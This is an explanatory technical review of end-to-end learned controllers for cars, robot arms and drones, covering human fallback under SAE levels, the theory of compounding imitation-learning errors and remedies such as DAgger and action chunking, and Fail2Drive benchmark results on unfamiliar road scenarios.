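# End-to-end learned controllers in fast, unexpected situations, and how human fallback is evaluated

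## What an end-to-end learned controller is, and what it means to fall back on a person

An end-to-end learned controller is a trained model that takes in sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs actions or a planned path, with no separately engineered decision rules in between. Engineers use such controllers to drive cars, move robot arms and fly small drones. The controllers learn from recorded or simulated experience, which never covers everything that can happen. For example, a sofa may fall off a lorry, a road crew may close both lanes, or someone may move a cup while a gripper is closing on it. The controller still has to output an action or a path while such an event unfolds.

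Many systems therefore keep a person as a fallback. That person may watch the road from behind the wheel, wait in the driver's seat for an alert, or answer questions remotely. Whether this works depends on how badly the controller degrades and whether the person can do anything useful in the time left.

### The loop from observation to action

Every controller of this kind repeats a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. UniAD, a research driving model from 2023, receives images from six cameras around the car, converts them into a view of the scene from above, and outputs a path for the car to follow. A simpler tracking controller can turn that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the cameras capture new images and the cycle repeats. If a van ahead brakes just after the cameras capture an image, the planned path cannot account for the braking until the next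 cycle.

A robot arm runs the same loop at a smaller scale. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the controller, which researchers also call a policy, as π(Aₜ | oₜ). Here oₜ is the observation at time t, which consists of the camera images, a written instruction, and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. Aₜ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model predicts in one run. For π0, a robot-arm model with 3.3 billion parameters, one desktop graphics card needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, while the arm can take up to 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. At that rate, each chunk must supply almost four commands before a newer one is ready. The time between capturing an observation and having the action ready is called the inference latency. A latency of 73 milliseconds hardly matters for folding towels,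 but a car at 100 km/h travels two metres in that time.

The older, modular way to build a self-driving car uses separate parts to detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and follow that path. Engineers can test, replace and debug each part separately. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may optimise detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that each hand-over between modules can discard information from the sensors. End-to-end designs have fewer components but are harder to interpret, a trade-off that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also describes.

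"Rule-based" describes how a controller reaches its decisions, whereas "modular" describes how engineers divide the system, so every part of a modular system could be learned. A clear rule-based example is PDMLite-F2D, a driver for the open simulator CARLA that reads the exact state of the simulated world and follows hand-written rules. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses this driver to check that its test routes are solvable.

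In practice, many systems combine end-to-end learning with other components. Guan and colleagues count a driving system as end-to-end even if it contains lane maps, object lists or safety filters, provided that training ties the learned parts to the final driving behaviour. Google's general models Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, are also hybrids. According to Kadam and Parsa, they control robot arms by writing and running control code instead of outputting the actions directly. Because the label "end-to-end" covers such different designs, it is of little help in explaining a failure without knowing which parts of the system were learned, and from what.

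### How controllers learn

Behaviour cloning trains a controller to copy the actions in recorded expert demonstrations. The method is easy to scale because logs of human driving are plentiful. But the experts in these logs mostly stay on course, so a controller that drifts off course enters states the logs hardly cover, and its errors can then grow.

In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, often in simulation, and receives a reward based on the outcome. Training adjusts the model towards actions that lead to higher rewards. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy directly from such trials, from model-based methods, which also learn to predict how the environment responds and use those predictions to plan or improve the policy.

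A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a type of controller that developers may train by either method. They start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output actions from camera input and instructions. The name dates from RT-2 in 2023, which represented robot actions as text tokens. Developers hope that general knowledge carries over, so that a robot can pick up an object that appears in none of its demonstrations. Lu and colleagues stress that most VLA models are still reactive, meaning that they go from the current observation to the next actions without modelling what a different action would lead to.

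World-action models are meant to fill that gap by predicting future observations together with the actions. Most current ones build on video generators, so they start with some ability to predict how scenes change but less ability to interpret language. Their predictions could help in unexpected situations, but Guan and colleagues warn that in driving, the predicted futures may be least accurate in the rare situations where planning needs them most.

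### What counts as unfamiliar

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Researchers call the new situations out of distribution. The term covers very different kinds of novelty, which Fail2Drive helps to separate. Fail2Drive is a set of 200 short CARLA routes with 17 new scenario classes.

A novel object is one that did not appear in training, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. The right response is to brake, which the controller has already learned, and the difficulty is recognising that it applies. In a novel layout, familiar objects are arranged in an unfamiliar way, such as cars parked at odd angles or a construction site missing its warning sign. Failures are harder to fix when the situation demands a novel behaviour. If trucks block both lanes, the car has to stop and wait, which the standard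 demonstrations rarely show. A controller could identify every truck correctly and still have no learned response that fits, so training it on more pictures of trucks would not help much.

These kinds of novelty can overlap. Hay bales across the whole road, for example, may be both a new object and a situation that calls for a new behaviour. The benchmark also includes changes that should not affect how the controller drives, such as a traffic cone in the neighbouring lane, and swerving for the cone is also a failure.

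The benchmark is useful because it pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic, so a difference in score reflects the change and not a harder junction. The scores still come from a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores a controller's plan on recorded scenes without carrying it out. A typical score is the average distance between the positions the controller planned and those the human driver reached. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it observes next, so a bad turn affects the rest of the test.

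Open-loop tests are inexpensive and use real recordings, but a planner that drives poorly can still score well. For example, a planner that ignores its cameras and simply extends the car's current speed and heading would do well on most stretches of road, where that is close to what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, it would hit the first stationary car in its lane. This example is only slightly exaggerated. Guan and colleagues cite research showing that driving models can rely heavily on the car's own motion data in open-loop tests and make little use of perception.

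Open-loop scores can also overstate how well a model drives because every recorded scene starts from where the human driver was. If the model plans half a metre too far left, it loses a little score in an open-loop test and begins the next scene back in the middle of the lane, whereas in a closed-loop test it has to continue from where its own plan put it. Open-loop scores can also understate how well a model drives, because they penalise a safe manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one.

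Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates new camera views as the tested car moves, but the other vehicles follow recorded paths and do not react to it. In fully reactive simulation the other vehicles do react, but they may behave unrealistically. Closed-loop evidence still deserves more weight for surprises, because the controller's ability to recover after its first imperfect response matters most there, and open-loop tests do not measure it.

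### Three claims that need separate tests

Many people worry that end-to-end controllers fail when something unexpected happens quickly. This worry combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The unfamiliarity claim is that learned controllers get worse in situations unlike their training. Paired routes test it directly.

The speed claim is that having little time makes this worse. "Fast" here refers to the time between the first sign of an event and the last moment at which an action can still change the outcome. A low score at speed is not enough to support the claim, because speed makes familiar driving harder as well. With P as the rate of success, the loss from unfamiliarity has to be larger when time is short:

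P(familiar, fast) − P(unfamiliar, fast) > P(familiar, slow) − P(unfamiliar, slow)

The generality claim is that the weakness is inherent to end-to-end learning rather than a result of particular data or training. To test it, researchers would have to keep the design and change the data, or put a modular system in the same unexpected situation. Modular systems can't be assumed to be robust, though, because Lu and colleagues describe the hand-designed representations in these systems as brittle under distribution shift too.

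A situation can be fast without being unfamiliar, as in drone racing. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that reached 100 km/h on an indoor track with 11 gates, finished two laps in as little as 16.56 seconds, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. However, the gates were of known size and stood in mapped positions. The system also mixes learned and conventional parts: one neural network picks out the gates in the image, a conventional filter estimates where the drone is, and a small onboard network then sends motor commands 500 times a second. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that no end-to-end vision system had yet combined champion-level flight with onboard computing and full transfer from simulation to reality. The *MonoRace* result therefore shows that learned control can be very fast, but gives little evidence of how it handles surprises.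 In a race against three other drones, the same system came third because it had no means of avoiding collisions.

Tabletop manipulation is the opposite case, unfamiliar but slow. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the models OpenVLA and π0 both succeed more than 90% of the time. Kadam and Parsa report that both fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. This strongly supports the unfamiliarity claim, at least for these two models, but does not support the speed claim. The later model π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, which is a first reason to doubt the simplest form of the generality claim. It is not clear from this result why π0.5 did better, because it differs from π0 in more than its training data.

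### Who the fallback is

For road vehicles, the standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It sorts automation features into six levels according to how they divide the driving between the person and the system.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching for events and responding | Fallback |
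|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a driver could cope | System | System |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system may steer and brake, but the person is a supervising driver who has to watch the road and step in without being prompted. The levels describe the system's design rather than people's behavior, so a person who looks at a phone still counts as the driver.

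At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must still be able to respond to an alert, which SAE International calls a request to intervene. After the alert, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this everywhere. If nobody responds, the vehicle may stop in its lane.

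At Levels 4 and 5, the system must reach a safe state by itself. SAE International calls this state a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches it by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. The system may offer a passenger the wheel, but safety must not depend on the passenger accepting.

SAE International defines fallback as the response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the feature was designed for. Under this definition, reacting to a child who runs into the road is part of ordinary driving rather than fallback, even when there is only a second to react. The driver is therefore responsible for it at Level 2, and the system is responsible from Level 3 upwards. A request to intervene that gives the driver several seconds to respond is not meant for such events.

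A remote human can be either a driver or an assistant. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, which SAE International does not count as automation. A remote assistant only gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, for example by confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag. Formally, the assistant helps the trip continue and is not the safety fallback.

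Wrong advice from a person can still make a safely stopped car drive on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In January 2026, an empty Level 4 Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hit. The car had time to stop and send the query, so the failure was not due to a lack of time.

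## Why small errors can grow when a learned controller acts on its own

A controller's own errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations, even when nothing around it has changed. Suppose a controller trained by behaviour cloning steers slightly too far left on a straight road. The car is now closer to the lane marking than the human drivers in the training data usually were, so the next camera image differs a little from the training images. This makes the model's next steering command more likely to be wrong. If that command moves the car further left, the following image differs even more. Researchers call this process compounding error. A human would steer back, but the demonstrations contain few examples of that correction.

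*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports small errors growing in this way in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller trained to copy a human's steering kept falling off a floating track. More demonstration laps did not help because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the controller was trained to copy a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The trained controller often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration showed how to get away from one.

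### How much a small error can cost

The standard bound on this damage comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let e be the probability that the controller picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task, which researchers call the horizon. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

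cost of the controller ≤ cost of the expert + eT²

If a controller has a chance e of making a mistake at each step, it makes about eT mistakes in a run of T steps. In the worst case, it never recovers from a single mistake, and each remaining step adds 1 to the total loss. At most T steps remain after each mistake, so eT mistakes can produce a total loss of about eT × T, or eT².

The controller in the kart game steered five times a second, so 20 seconds of play is T = 100 steps. With e = 0.01, an average run would contain one bad step if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound allows an added cost of 0.01 × 100² = 100. Since each step has a cost of at most 1, the total over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible outcome here.

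The controller in this example has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing all 100 steps without a mistake. If it never recovers from a mistake, an average run of 100 steps contains about 37 bad steps, compared with about 0.5 in a run of 10 steps. A run that is ten times as long therefore has about 70 times as many bad steps. Real driving errors are mostly not permanent, so eT² is an upper limit on the added error rather than a forecast. Still, Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the added error does grow with the square of the number of steps.

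### DAgger: labels for the states the learner reaches

If the trouble is that demonstrations lack the learner's own mistakes, an obvious fix is to collect data on those mistakes. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a controller on expert demonstrations.
2. Let that controller act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
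4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

In the kart game, the controller almost never fell off the track after five training rounds of about one lap each, and never fell off after 15. In the Mario game, the controller learned to get unstuck because the later training data contained many examples of being stuck.

The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of T with u, the largest extra cost that can result if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. With enough rounds of data collection, the added cost is at most about uTe′, where e′ is the lowest average error that any single controller of the chosen type achieves on the states collected.

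This bound grows only linearly in T if u stays fixed as the task gets longer, which requires the expert to be able to recover from any single mistake within a few steps. An expert can do this when a car is 20 centimetres off centre on an open road. On a cliff road, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

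DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, and the learner must be allowed to make mistakes while it acts. This is easy in a game but harder in traffic, and variants for human experts address it by letting the expert take the controls.

### When exact agreement is possible

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that changing the training loss can remove much of the gap between cloning and interactive methods. The eT² bound had long suggested that cloning is inherently worse, but the analysis behind it counts how often the controller's action differs from the expert's. Foster and colleagues instead study the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. This loss is higher when the model gives the expert's action a lower probability.

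For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward in a run, and |Π| is the number of different controllers the model could represent. The horizon does not appear directly. If a run earns one point for success however long it takes, a longer task need not be harder to learn. If each step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and so the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically.

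The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the controller and the expert disagree at least once during a run. The loss in one run can't exceed R, so the average loss is at most pR. Until their first disagreement, the two visit the same states, so p is the same whether the expert or the controller is acting. So if p is low on the expert's runs, it is also low on the controller's. Training with the logarithmic loss lowers p as the number of demonstrations grows.

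This is compatible with the earlier arithmetic. If the controller makes a mistake on 1% of steps, the chance p of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is 63%, which is poor. Lowering p to 5% would require a mistake rate of about 0.05% per step. Under the new analysis, demonstrations remove mistakes faster than the older analysis implied, though each mistake is no less harmful.

The result depends on two further assumptions. The controller must use the same parameters at every step, which nearly all neural controllers do. The model must also be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful. For example, a human driver may slow down for a siren that the cameras cannot pick up, and no function of the camera images can reproduce that response. Under the usual measure of such a mismatch, the bound again depends on the horizon.

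The experiments fit this reading. Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network design as the expert, and the loss did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did grow on a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies learners that cannot observe everything their expert can, found that performance depended strongly on the horizon for cloning and less so for DAgger. It attributes this more to models that cannot match the expert than to a shortage of data. DAgger thus remains useful when the model cannot match the expert, which is the most likely situation for real robots.

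### When actions are continuous

Exact agreement with the expert makes sense as a measure for a game with buttons for left, right and jump, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. A controller that outputs 2.31 degrees where the expert chose 2.30 does not match exactly, and it will keep missing at almost every step however much data it gets. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a version of this, showing that a learner can get ever closer to a smooth function and still almost never hit its exact value. A more useful test for continuous actions is whether small distances between the learner's actions and the expert's stay small.

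Small errors can grow even in systems that are stable in the strong sense that the effect of a small disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that are stable in this sense both when left alone and when the expert is in control, with a smooth expert that makes no random choices. The learner sees only expert demonstrations and does not know the rules by which the system moves. Suppose it produces a smooth controller that depends only on the current state, and any randomness the controller adds is the same in every state. Then, in the worst case, the controller's error when acting for T steps is at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

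A small example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Imagine two systems, A and B, in which a small sideways error is multiplied at each step by

- 1.5 + k in system A
- −0.875 + k in system B

where k is how strongly the controller responds to a sideways error. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. System A therefore needs k between −2.5 and −0.5, and system B needs k between −0.125 and 1.875. No value works for both.

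Each expert uses a k that suits its own system. But the demonstrations never include a sideways error, so they look identical in A and B, and the learner can't tell from them which k to use. Each system settles if left alone, but the learner has to copy the movements that the expert did demonstrate, and copying them cancels an interaction that kept system A stable.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained controllers on a task of this kind, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, so an open-loop test would have shown steady progress, but the error in actual runs rose. Random noise did better than every learned controller they tried.

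The worst case is more severe if the system is unstable when left alone, as a walking robot is. The error can then double with each step, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations avoids this, whatever kind of controller it produces. These proofs establish that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning limits how much errors compound when the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

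The results look contradictory only if "error" means the same thing in all of them.

| Result | What it assumes | How the loss can grow with T |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A known rate of mismatched actions on the expert's states | Quadratically |
| DAgger, from Ross and colleagues | An expert who labels the learner's states and can quickly undo any one mistake | Linearly |
| Foster and colleagues | Actions that can match exactly, and a model able to represent the expert | Not at all if the total reward is fixed, otherwise linearly |
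| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable systems | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, narrow demonstrations, simple controllers | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable systems | As above, but with any controller | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |

The quadratic bound still holds for continuous actions, but the mismatch rate e is then close to 1, so the bound exceeds the maximum possible cost. None of the proofs depends on cameras or an end-to-end design, so a modular system whose planner learned by cloning could drift in the same way.

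### Two remedies and their conditions

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for an engineer who cannot keep an expert available. The engineer can change how the controller acts or how the expert collects data.

With action chunking, the robot carries out a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk, before the model receives a new observation. In the example above, the damage came from the controller repeatedly responding to its own error. It doesn't respond during a chunk, so a stable system has time to absorb the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in a run then stays within a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

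The proof assumes that the system is stable when left alone and that the chunks of actions are long enough for errors to shrink. The robot must also carry out the whole chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only the first does not help. The system dynamics implied by the model must also be stable, though they need not be correct.

Many robot arms plausibly meet the stability condition, because the learned model only sets a target position for the gripper and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. On a difficult simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

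For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend noise injection, a simple form of exploratory data collection. The expert acts as usual, but the system adds a small random disturbance to each command. The dataset records the command the expert intended, not the disturbed one, so the model is trained on the expert's corrections of small deviations. Unlike DAgger, this takes only one round of data collection, and the learner never has to act during it.

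Here the system may be unstable on its own, but the expert must be able to stabilise it. The motion and the controllers must be smooth, and the noise must not be too large. Some runs must also be free of noise, because noisy runs drift from the expert's normal path and a model trained only on them would learn that path poorly. Under these conditions, the error grows at most linearly with T. In simulated running tasks, the method performed about as well as DAgger. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots, and the same presumably applies to cars in traffic.

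### Does chunking work for the reason the theory gives?

Chunking clearly helps in practice, but whether stability is the main reason is less clear. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common explanation, that longer chunks mean fewer decisions and so fewer chances for errors to build up. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* on 90 simulated tasks from LIBERO, using controllers that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. These delayed controllers made as many decisions as ordinary ones and still matched or beat chunking.

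Chunking seems to help partly because people act with a delay. In the demonstrations, the best predictor of a person's action was what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. Lazzati and colleagues also found that a chunking model works somewhat like an ensemble, because it learns to predict each action from several earlier moments. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but a delayed controller reduces it too.

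Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability condition itself by adding a small error to one movement command in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and tracking whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. The deviation clearly shrank in only a few states and clearly grew in more, but most states gave no clear result. Letting the model replan at every step seldom turned growth into shrinkage. Growth was usually fastest just after the disturbance, so short measurements overstate it. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues is still valid, but Goyal's measurements make it doubtful that its main condition holds throughout real manipulation tasks.

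### Events the theory leaves out

In all this work, the controller reaches unfamiliar states through its own errors, because the surroundings are assumed to follow the same rules during and after the demonstrations. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van breaks that assumption, since the controller sees an unfamiliar image without having made a mistake. Even a controller that copies the expert perfectly in every demonstrated state has no guarantee of responding well at that moment.

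The remedies for compounding errors also don't prepare a controller for someone suddenly stepping into the road. DAgger would help only if this happened while the learner was collecting data. Noise injection produces examples of correcting a wobble but none of braking for a person. The theory becomes relevant again after the car's first response, because a hard swerve can leave the car at an angle that few demonstrations contain, and errors can compound from there.

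Chunking may even make matters worse, because its benefit in the theory comes from ignoring new observations for a few steps.

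## Driving models on roads with obstacles and events absent from their training

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues published in April 2026, measures how driving models perform when the road itself is unfamiliar, rather than when their own compounding errors lead them into unfamiliar states. Earlier CARLA benchmarks mostly reused the scenario types and objects on which the models had trained, so a model can do well on them by memorising, for example, what CARLA's construction sites look like.

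### Route pairs and scores

Fail2Drive's 200 routes form 100 matched pairs, each with one ordinary and one altered route. All are in Town13, a 100 km² CARLA map with residential, industrial and rural areas. Routes average 219 metres and test a single event, which makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. Developers may use models pretrained on internet data, but may not train on Fail2Drive's routes, scenarios or objects.

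The 17 new scenario classes fall into four categories:

- events that call for new behaviour, such as a completely blocked road
- unfamiliar obstacles that the car has to steer around, such as a playground slide in the lane
- unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop, such as an animal on the road or a car ahead that brakes without brake lights
- distractions that the car should ignore, such as a picture of a child on a bus stop

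The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic violation. If a car finishes the route but its infractions reduce the factor to 0.6, it scores 60. The success rate is stricter. It is the share of routes that the car finishes with a perfect driving score, so a light scrape counts as a failure just as a head-on crash does. Fail2Drive combines the two in a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of them:

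harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with one front camera, had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on the ordinary routes, which gives a harmonic mean of 2 × 82.6 × 79.3 / 161.9 = 80.9. On the altered routes, its driving score was 71.7 and its success rate was 55.0%, so the harmonic mean fell by 23.1% to 62.2. The success rate fell by 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% of its starting value. The driving score fell by only 13.2%, because a car that hits something can still earn credit for the distance it covers.

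### Where the seven models lost points

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models with three random seeds each, along with PDMLite-F2D, their rule-based reference driver.

| Model | Main input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
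| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The success rate of the seven learned models fell by 22.8% on average, or about 15 percentage points. Some of the weaker models already scored too low to fall much. TCP's driving score, for example, went from 24.7 to 24.5. The closer analysis therefore covers only the four strongest models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

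Among these four, the harmonic mean fell by an average of 53.6% for new behaviours, 33.6% for steering around unfamiliar obstacles and 7.2% for slowing or stopping. When the right response was to ignore the novelty, the average drop was about 4%, and HiP-AD scored slightly higher than on the ordinary routes.

The 53.6% drop probably overstates the effect of novelty. For most steering and braking events, the ordinary route contains a familiar event of the same kind, such as a pedestrian in place of an animal. But the ordinary route has no event to match a blocked road, so that comparison is between an uneventful drive and a difficult one. Some of the drop might remain even if blocked roads were common in the training data.

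Time pressure does not explain the pattern either. A truck parked across the road gives a car more warning than a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, yet the models' performance fell far more in the category that contains the truck. The categories differ in much besides time, so this comparison is not a proper test of the speed claim. Hazards that appear suddenly need separate tests.

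### Driving on when the road is closed

In the fully blocked scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close off the whole road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. PlanT's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, the largest drop of the four. TransFuser++ had the smallest drop, 26.7%, but did not stop reliably. In one run it detected a vehicle across the road, planned to continue at full speed, and crashed.

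The wall scenario is harder still. A large wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it has a full-size photograph of a road on it. Every model's harmonic mean fell from around 100 to 0, so none succeeded even with the plain brick wall. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. TransFuser++ failed even though it has LiDAR as well as a camera. LiDAR is a laser sensor that measures the distance to a surface whatever picture is on it, so a photograph alone shouldn't mislead it.

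When a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane, the car should follow at a safe distance or overtake safely. The models often drove too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it had collisions in 87% of runs. It did plan to slow down, but its text output often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there. It is doubtful that generating such text helps these models drive. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang et al., 2026) found that the text improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of the routes in Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark, and made it worse on 23.6%.

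These models can brake for animals and obscured stop signs, but in ambiguous situations they mostly keep following the lane when they should stop and wait. Part of the reason is that the obstacles in CARLA's standard scenarios always leave a way past.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found large differences in whether models stop at a gap that is too narrow. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them from run to run. Each model had 12 runs at the four narrowest widths, where a car could not pass with a safe margin. TransFuser++ and a newer related model, TFv6, stopped every time, and HiP-AD stopped 11 times. SimLingo and another recent model, BridgeDrive, never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car up to 55 metres. So end-to-end models can learn to stop at a gap that is too narrow, at least when the obstacles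 are ordinary cars. However, TFv6 also did not drive through in a third of the runs where the gap was wide enough.

The driving score can hide this difference. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 by forcing its way through, while the drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Fail2Drive partly avoids the problem because its obstacle disappears after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish. Its success rate also counts any collision as a failure.

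A useful fallback needs more than added caution; it also has to include a way to get the car moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a test in which a monitor signaled the driving model SparseDriveV2 to slow down whenever the scores of its candidate paths were uncertain. The success rate on the altered routes fell from 52.5% to 32.5%. In a run with a different braking method, the car avoided the crash but then stalled until time ran out.

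### Shortcuts

Many of these failures are examples of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that usually accompanied the right action in training rather than on what made that action right. In CARLA, a construction site normally comes with a large warning sign and a row of cones. A model can learn to change lanes when these appear without learning that it must avoid anything in its lane.

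Fail2Drive exposes driving models' reliance on shortcuts by removing a cue and leaving the obstacle. When the main warning sign was missing, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.2 to 0. PlanT depended on the cones instead, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when only the sign remained. SimLingo's score fell less at the altered sites, from 75.7 to 56.1.

The benchmark also includes scenes that keep the cue but move the obstacle out of the car's path. When a construction site was beside the road, several models slowed down or prepared to change lanes, and PlanT swerved as if the site were directly ahead. PlanT also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, in a position similar to that of a cone in CARLA's construction scenario.

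Shortcuts also explain why the models did so badly with large, plainly visible objects that had never appeared in the lane during training. Their harmonic means on these routes were between 11 and 23. Many of the objects come from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

Some shortcuts involve assumptions about other road users. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the driving model's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT collided more often when an ordinary car did so than when an emergency vehicle did.

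A model's score can fall even when it hasn't missed anything. SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% when the signs had snow or stickers on them. It still recognised the signs, but was penalised for stopping too far from the line.

### How much of the problem is perception

PlanT 2.0 is the most useful model for judging whether poor perception explains the lower scores on the altered routes. It receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so a poor camera image cannot make it miss a truck. Its harmonic mean still fell by 25.0%, more than any other model's, which suggests that poor perception is not the whole problem. It had the best result of the seven models on the ordinary routes but finished behind TransFuser++ on the altered ones.

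A model with accurate object positions can therefore still fail at the learned step of choosing a path, as TransFuser++ did when it detected the vehicle across the road and drove into it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar gap between perception and action in driving models that reason before they act.

These results don't show that the other models perceive unfamiliar objects well. TransFuser++ sometimes failed to detect an obstacle clearly visible in its LiDAR data. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like a pedestrian, than to pigs and crocodiles. Both models often detected a car parked at an unusual angle as if it stood at the usual CARLA angle, but TransFuser++ sometimes steered around it anyway.

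Better perception also helps when the system uses it well. *AutoAgent0* checks a model's planned path against hand-written rules about collisions and drivable space. Giving those rules the simulator's true scene data raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, averaged over ordinary and altered routes. PlanT also had true positions, but it had learned how to respond to particular arrangements of objects, whereas the rules check whether a path is clear.

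### Limits of the benchmark

The CARLA simulator has a small set of standard objects and layouts, so models can easily learn shortcuts. A commercial model trained on large amounts of real driving has presumably encountered more variety, so these percentages may not apply to it. Gerstenecker and colleagues still consider robustness in CARLA a prerequisite for robustness on real roads.

Because the routes are short, errors that start with a swerve have little time to compound.

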